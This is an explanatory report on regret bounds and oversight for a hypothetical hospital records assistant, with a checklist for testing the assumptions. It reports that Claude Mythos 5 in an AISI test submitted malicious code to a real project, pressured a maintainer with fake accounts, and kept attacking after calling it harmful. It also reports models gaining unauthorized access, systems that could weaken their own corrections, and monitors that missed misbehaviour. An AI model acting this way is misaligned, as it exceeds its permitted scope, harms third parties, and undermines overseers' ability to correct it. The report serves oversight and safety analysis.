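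They prove that caution is necessary. Suppose that strange inputs are common enough for the average distance from the origin to be infinite. This happens, for example, if one input in 1,000 is more than 1,000 away, one in a million is more than a million away, and so on. If the reward for committing is $1 - L\|x\|$, an agent that always commits in the first round has an expected loss of

$$L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\| - 1 = \infty.$$

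Standard bandit algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first trial does not help.

They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose that there are $T$ rounds and every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin. Committing either always earns 1 or always earns $1 - LT$, and the agent can't tell which without trying. With $L = 1$ and a million rounds, never committing loses 1,000,000 if committing was good, while a single trial loses 999,999 if it was bad. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent loses at least about 500,000 on average whatever it does. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with one large loss instead of a trap.

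Between these extremes, an agent can learn by experimenting only where a mistake would be affordable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides it into small cells. Outside the ball it always abstains. Inside, it commits in each cell until the results show with high confidence that committing is harmful there, and then abstains in that cell permanently. In $n$ dimensions, and for a fixed amount of noise, the expected regret is at most of order

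$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot\Pr\big[\|x\|\ge\ln T\big].$$

The second term counts the opportunities the agent misses by abstaining on strange inputs. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution. For a million requests the radius is about 13.8, so with $L = 1$ the loss from any single mistake is at most about 14. But even in one dimension, with constants dropped, the bound guarantees nothing until about 25 million requests.

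The model has no true traps. Liaw and Plaut note that any particular loss stops being catastrophic once $T$ is large enough, which isn't true of a leaked archive. The records assistant also has no action that always earns zero. Refusing to act is harmless when a marketing firm wants a mailing list, but it may be fatal when an emergency doctor needs to know a patient's allergies. And the assistant would have to observe the harm its releases cause, but patients may never discover that harm.

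### An overseer who is safe and answers in time

Each method that asks for help can guarantee little more safety than its overseer provides. Suppose the staff cause a catastrophe in one decision out of a million. Their own chance of handling a million requests without a catastrophe is 37 per cent, and an assistant with a regret of 0.14 is guaranteed only a 32 per cent chance. To raise their own chance to 99 per cent, the staff would have to cause one less than once in 100 million decisions. Plaut and colleagues argue that perhaps nobody should automate an application that has no almost perfectly safe overseer.

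Random mistakes by the staff did little harm when the assistant could average over many answers. Here it acts on each answer immediately, so a single mistake can cause a catastrophe. The assistant also asks about requests that are unfamiliar to it, and these may be unfamiliar to the staff too. Testing the staff on ordinary requests would therefore be a poor way to judge how safely they would answer the assistant's questions.

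In all these methods the overseer chooses the action instead of approving one that the agent proposes. One reason to prefer this, according to Cohen and Hutter, is that a person monitoring an agent may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never stumble into it when acting alone. But choosing actions is more work for the overseer than approving them. The 111,000 queries in the one-dimensional example come to about 300 a day, or one every five minutes, day and night.

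The theorems also assume that nothing happens while the overseer thinks. Plaut and colleagues mention a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 55 metres if the driver takes two seconds to respond. When delay is dangerous, the system needs a safe way to wait, and its designers have to establish separately that it has one. Queries may also come in bursts. When a new kind of request appears, an assistant that asks about everything unfamiliar may send the staff hundreds of questions in one morning.

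### A distance that detects unfamiliar cases

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' work only has to compute the distance to the nearest relevant earlier query. It does not need to know $L$ or how to describe inputs as points in space. But the distance must reflect differences in risk. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumped at exactly 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would need to be far apart, even though they are almost the same size. Plaut and colleagues proved that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the policy class has finite VC dimension.

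The assumption could fail in the hospital, as the earlier example of patients' home addresses shows. No recorded feature distinguished the five dangerous requests from the safe ones, so the distance between them is zero, and the assistant would treat the dangerous requests as familiar and release the addresses without asking. Adding features might separate the two groups, but each feature adds a dimension, and the guarantee is already vacuous in ten dimensions. A large $L$ also weakens the guarantee, because the regret bound is proportional to $L$. In one dimension, the bound would rise from 0.14 to 7 if $L$ were 50.

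Existing methods for detecting unusual inputs might provide a usable measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues call it an open question whether these methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. The follow-up lists perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs as a major unsolved problem.

The methods of Kosoy and Cohen do not use distances but make a comparable assumption, that the true model is on the list of candidates. The assistant asks for help when plausible models disagree, so if they all wrongly classify a forged court order as genuine, it releases the file without asking. An adversary who studied the assistant would try to produce such cases, and could make a dangerous request look familiar under either test by copying the format and wording of ordinary ones.

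## Checking whether a deployed system meets the assumptions

If a forged court order fooled the assistant, that would show that the assistant did not meet the conditions of the theorem the hospital relied on, not that the theorem was false. Before relying on a bound, the hospital needs evidence that the assistant updates by a method the theorem covers and that the rules it can learn include a good enough one. It also needs evidence that corrections still change what the assistant does and that somebody notices its mistakes.

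### Gradient descent on neural networks

Halving and Hedge work with a list of rules, but most current AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the latest loss fastest. The update is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$, where $w_t$ lists the parameters in round $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) and $\eta$ is the step size.

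The usual regret proof follows the distance from $w_t$ to the comparator's parameters $u$:

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 = \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Let $D$ be the distance at the start and $G$ the length of the largest gradient. A squared distance can't fall below zero, so adding up all the rounds and setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt T)$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot(w_t-u) \le DG\sqrt T.$$

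So far the argument works for any loss that has a gradient. The last step requires the loss to be convex, which means its graph never lies below any of its tangents. The system's loss in each round then exceeds the comparator's by at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-u)$, so the regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$. With $D = G = 1$, the bound is 1,000 over a million rounds.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so training can get stuck. In the 2018 discussion of his research plans, Christiano gave the example of a system that earns a reward only if it gets three things right. If it gets none right, getting one right earns nothing, so the gradient is zero and the system does not change. The inequality above still holds, because its left side is zero, but the regret can be a million. Christiano's remedy was to let the overseer penalize each mistake by the amount of reward a fully trained system would lose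 by making it.

He still expected neural networks to behave as if a bound of order $\sqrt T$ held, if the comparator is the best model that training can find rather than the best possible network. He argued that when gradient descent misses the optimum, it holds back aligned and unaligned models alike. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one. In 2021 he described this argument as heuristic. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and would change his mind if new ones were not.

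This may reassure a developer competing with less careful rivals. It helps a hospital less, because the best model that training can find may still release the wrong files.

In the 2018 discussion, Christiano told the commenter that he did not have an explicit class of rules in mind. The commenter then asked whether anyone could derive a regret bound without knowing the size of the class. For neural networks, knowing the size would not help much, because a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. Even if Hedge could store a weight for each setting, its bound would guarantee nothing for about the first 5.5 billion requests.

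The commenter also worried that a method with no useful proof might work well for years and then encounter a hard case. Christiano thought developers could check by experiment whether training was working, since no adversary would be trying to make it fail. This reasoning applies less well to the records assistant, because applicants may adapt to it.

The hospital can still measure how regret grows. From time to time, it could train a fresh copy of the model on a random half of the corrections so far and test it on the other half. It would then subtract the number of mistakes the copy made from the number the assistant made on the same requests when they first arrived. If the difference doubles each time the number of requests quadruples, regret is growing like $\sqrt T$. If it quadruples too, regret is growing linearly.

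### Networks that stop learning

Long training can make a network worse at learning anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of eight sizes on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language (Vietnamese), measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

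At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually became slower to learn it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models (5 million and 12 million parameters) and after the seventh for a model with 83 million. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The models also slowed when the mix of languages stayed constant.

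Corrections alone would probably not reduce the hospital assistant's ability to learn. A million corrections of 500 tokens each come to half a billion tokens, while the 83-million-parameter model was trained on 280 billion before its ability to learn declined. However, developers train large models on trillions of tokens before the first correction, and the result for a constant mix suggests that this training contributes to the decline too. The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million parameters, so it is hard to say when a much larger one would start to learn more slowly. If it did, tracking regret would increase most, because the assistant would make more mistakes after each change of policy.

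Loss of plasticity may also depend on how suddenly the work changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) found on four benchmarks that networks lost much less plasticity when one task blended gradually into the next. The paper's proof assumes that each good solution lies in a bowl-shaped region where the loss is strongly convex. A small change in the task moves the bowl only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. The proof shows that the model can keep up with a nearby solution, but not that it stays close to the best model available.

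Liu and Mou suggest softening abrupt changes by mixing old and new examples and changing the proportions gradually. A hospital that did this after a change in the law would keep training its assistant on some answers that had become illegal.

### Whether a good rule is in the class

Kosoy raised a different objection, this one to a regret bound from Kosoy's own work on AI systems that ask users questions to learn what they believe and want. The bound assumes that the system can model the user accurately. If the user's beliefs are too complex for it to model, the bound guarantees nothing, though the system may still learn enough to act on some of the patterns it finds. It could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without modeling the user well enough to avoid one. For example, an assistant might be able to find and send any file in the archive but unable to model why a nurse would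 hesitate to give out an address.

Christiano's plan relies on the opposite expectation. He would assume machine learning is good enough to do something with a large impact, then argue that the tasks needed to do it safely are not much harder. Nobody has proved this in general, so developers would have to show it for each system.

Kosoy proposed a second condition that should hold even when the system's model of the user is wrong. It compares two histories for each event $S$ that the system can observe, such as the day the hospital replaces its assistant. A safe baseline policy runs until $S$ in the first history, and the assistant runs until $S$ in the second. After $S$, both histories follow the policy that is best by the user's own standards. The assistant's dangerousness is the value of the first history minus the value of the second, and it should be close to zero or negative for every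 $S$.

Suppose the baseline is to pass every request to the staff. Before the assistant is replaced, it saves them 1,000 hours but also leaks files, and the leak causes harm equivalent to 50,000 hours after the replacement. The assistant's dangerousness is 49,000, although counting only up to $S$ would give a gain of 1,000.

To meet the condition, a system could test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. It would act only where those tests showed that an action was safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. If it predicts 1,000 answers without an error, its error rate on questions from the same source is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds even if no rule in its class is right. But Kosoy pointed out that users may change their answers when they hear a counterargument, and a system cannot rule out a persuasive counterargument by sampling.

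The hospital can also look for requests that appear identical to the assistant but have different right answers, like the earlier requests for home addresses. A second reviewer with access to the full files can check whether the right answers really differ or whether the staff made a mistake.

### Corrections that no longer have an effect

Regret theorems assume that the update rule and the class of candidate rules are fixed in advance. In 2018 Christiano was already concerned that a model given unfamiliar inputs might fail by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a system that can edit its own learning process could become impossible to correct even while that mechanism keeps running. It could make its updates less sensitive to feedback, change how it assigns blame for errors,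 or drop the candidate rules that corrections would favour. This could happen without any hostility towards people, because if corrections tend to lower the quantity that the system maximizes, edits that weaken them will tend to raise it.

With Hedge, this loss could be almost complete. Suppose the records assistant halves its learning rate after every 10,000 requests. After 200,000 requests, the rate is about a millionth of what it was. If some rule were then wrong on every one of the remaining 800,000 requests, the hospital's records would contain 800,000 corrections and 800,000 updates, but the rule's weight would fall by only about 0.01 per cent in total. A single mistake at the start would have cut it by 0.7 per cent.

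Wang and colleagues also report a small experiment, but it adds little support for the theoretical point. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, with a spread of more than 0.3 points around each figure. Neither classifier edited its own learning process. The theoretical point doesn't depend on the experiment, because a bound for one update rule does not apply after the system replaces that rule.

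The hospital should therefore find out whether its assistant can write to its own training code, training data or memory. Wang and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any edit that makes the system harder to correct, and stress that the system must not be able to edit the gate. They also suggest applying a fixed batch of corrections at intervals and measuring how much the system changes, which is similar to the Vietnamese test. Each month the hospital could use 200 corrections to teach a copy of its assistant an invented policy, test the copy on new, related requests, and then discard it.

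Asking the assistant what it would do is a much weaker test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test.

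After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would be harmful and outside the permitted scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 samples. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often recognized that it might be in a test.

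The experiment shows that a correct answer to a question is poor evidence of correct behaviour during a long task. It doesn't show that a training correction would have failed, because it changed the information given to the model and did not retrain it. The episode also differs from the failure Kosoy described, since the model could work out that the attack was harmful and attacked anyway.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

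Overseers can't correct a mistake they don't notice. A recent incident at OpenAI, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), gives some idea of how long detection can take. An agent reached an external chatbot, and a monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began a review three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

AISI took longer to discover its July incident. The activity began on 25 July, according to a passage from the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents had targeted real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI later searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK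 cyber test*.

A search of past records can also miss cases. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August 2026 it realized that the search had left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January.

The table applies these delays to the records assistant, assuming that a million requests arrive evenly over a year and that every correction takes equally long. The last column uses the earlier formula for delayed feedback.

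| Case | Time until someone stopped or found it | Requests decided meanwhile | Hedge's limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | Under 3 hours | 320 | 33,400 |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | 8,200 | 169,000 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | About 7 months | 580,000 | No guarantee |

These are only the cases that someone found, and monitoring also has gaps. The evaluation group METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). That figure covers the traffic a monitor could check, which may be far more than people review.

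The effect of a gap in monitoring depends on which cases fall into it. Suppose monitoring covers 75 per cent of the hospital's requests and catches every mistake among them. If the unmonitored requests are a random sample, the halving algorithm's limit of ten mistakes rises to about 13 on average. But if one of the ten policy questions comes up only in the unmonitored quarter, the assistant could answer it wrongly 250,000 times.

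Monitors that read a model's reasoning can miss mistakes too. In the simulated replays, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs, so investigators can often reconstruct what happened once they know where to look. But this may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

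A lack of serious harm so far does not show that monitoring works. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring directly.

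The hospital can estimate how many mistakes its staff miss by having two people review the same decisions independently. Suppose the first finds 60 mistakes, the second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's mistakes, so probably found about half of all mistakes, which suggests a total of about 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake, the true number is higher. The hospital can also check the estimate by planting known mistakes among the decisions.

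### Checklist

If any of these signs appears, the hospital should stop relying on the bound until it has found the cause. Even if none appears, the assumptions could still fail on kinds of requests the tests didn't cover.

| Assumption | How to check | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The update rule has sublinear regret | Compare the assistant's past mistakes with those of a freshly trained copy | The excess grows in proportion to the number of requests |
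| The system can still learn | Teach a copy the same kind of new material at regular intervals | Each copy needs more examples than the last |
| A good rule is in the class | Test on corrections kept out of training, and look for identical-looking requests | Errors level off too high, or identical-looking requests have different right answers |
| Corrections change behaviour | After a correction, include similar cases in ordinary work | The assistant gives the right answer when asked but repeats the mistake at work, or fixes only the exact case corrected |
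| The system cannot weaken its own corrections | Review its write access and keep an outside record of every change to training | An unapproved change appears, or the same batch of corrections has less effect than before |
| Someone notices mistakes | Plant known mistakes and compare two independent reviews | Reviewers miss planted mistakes, or outsiders find errors first |
| Corrections arrive in time | Record the time from each mistake to the resulting update | The delay is longer than the one used to calculate the bound |
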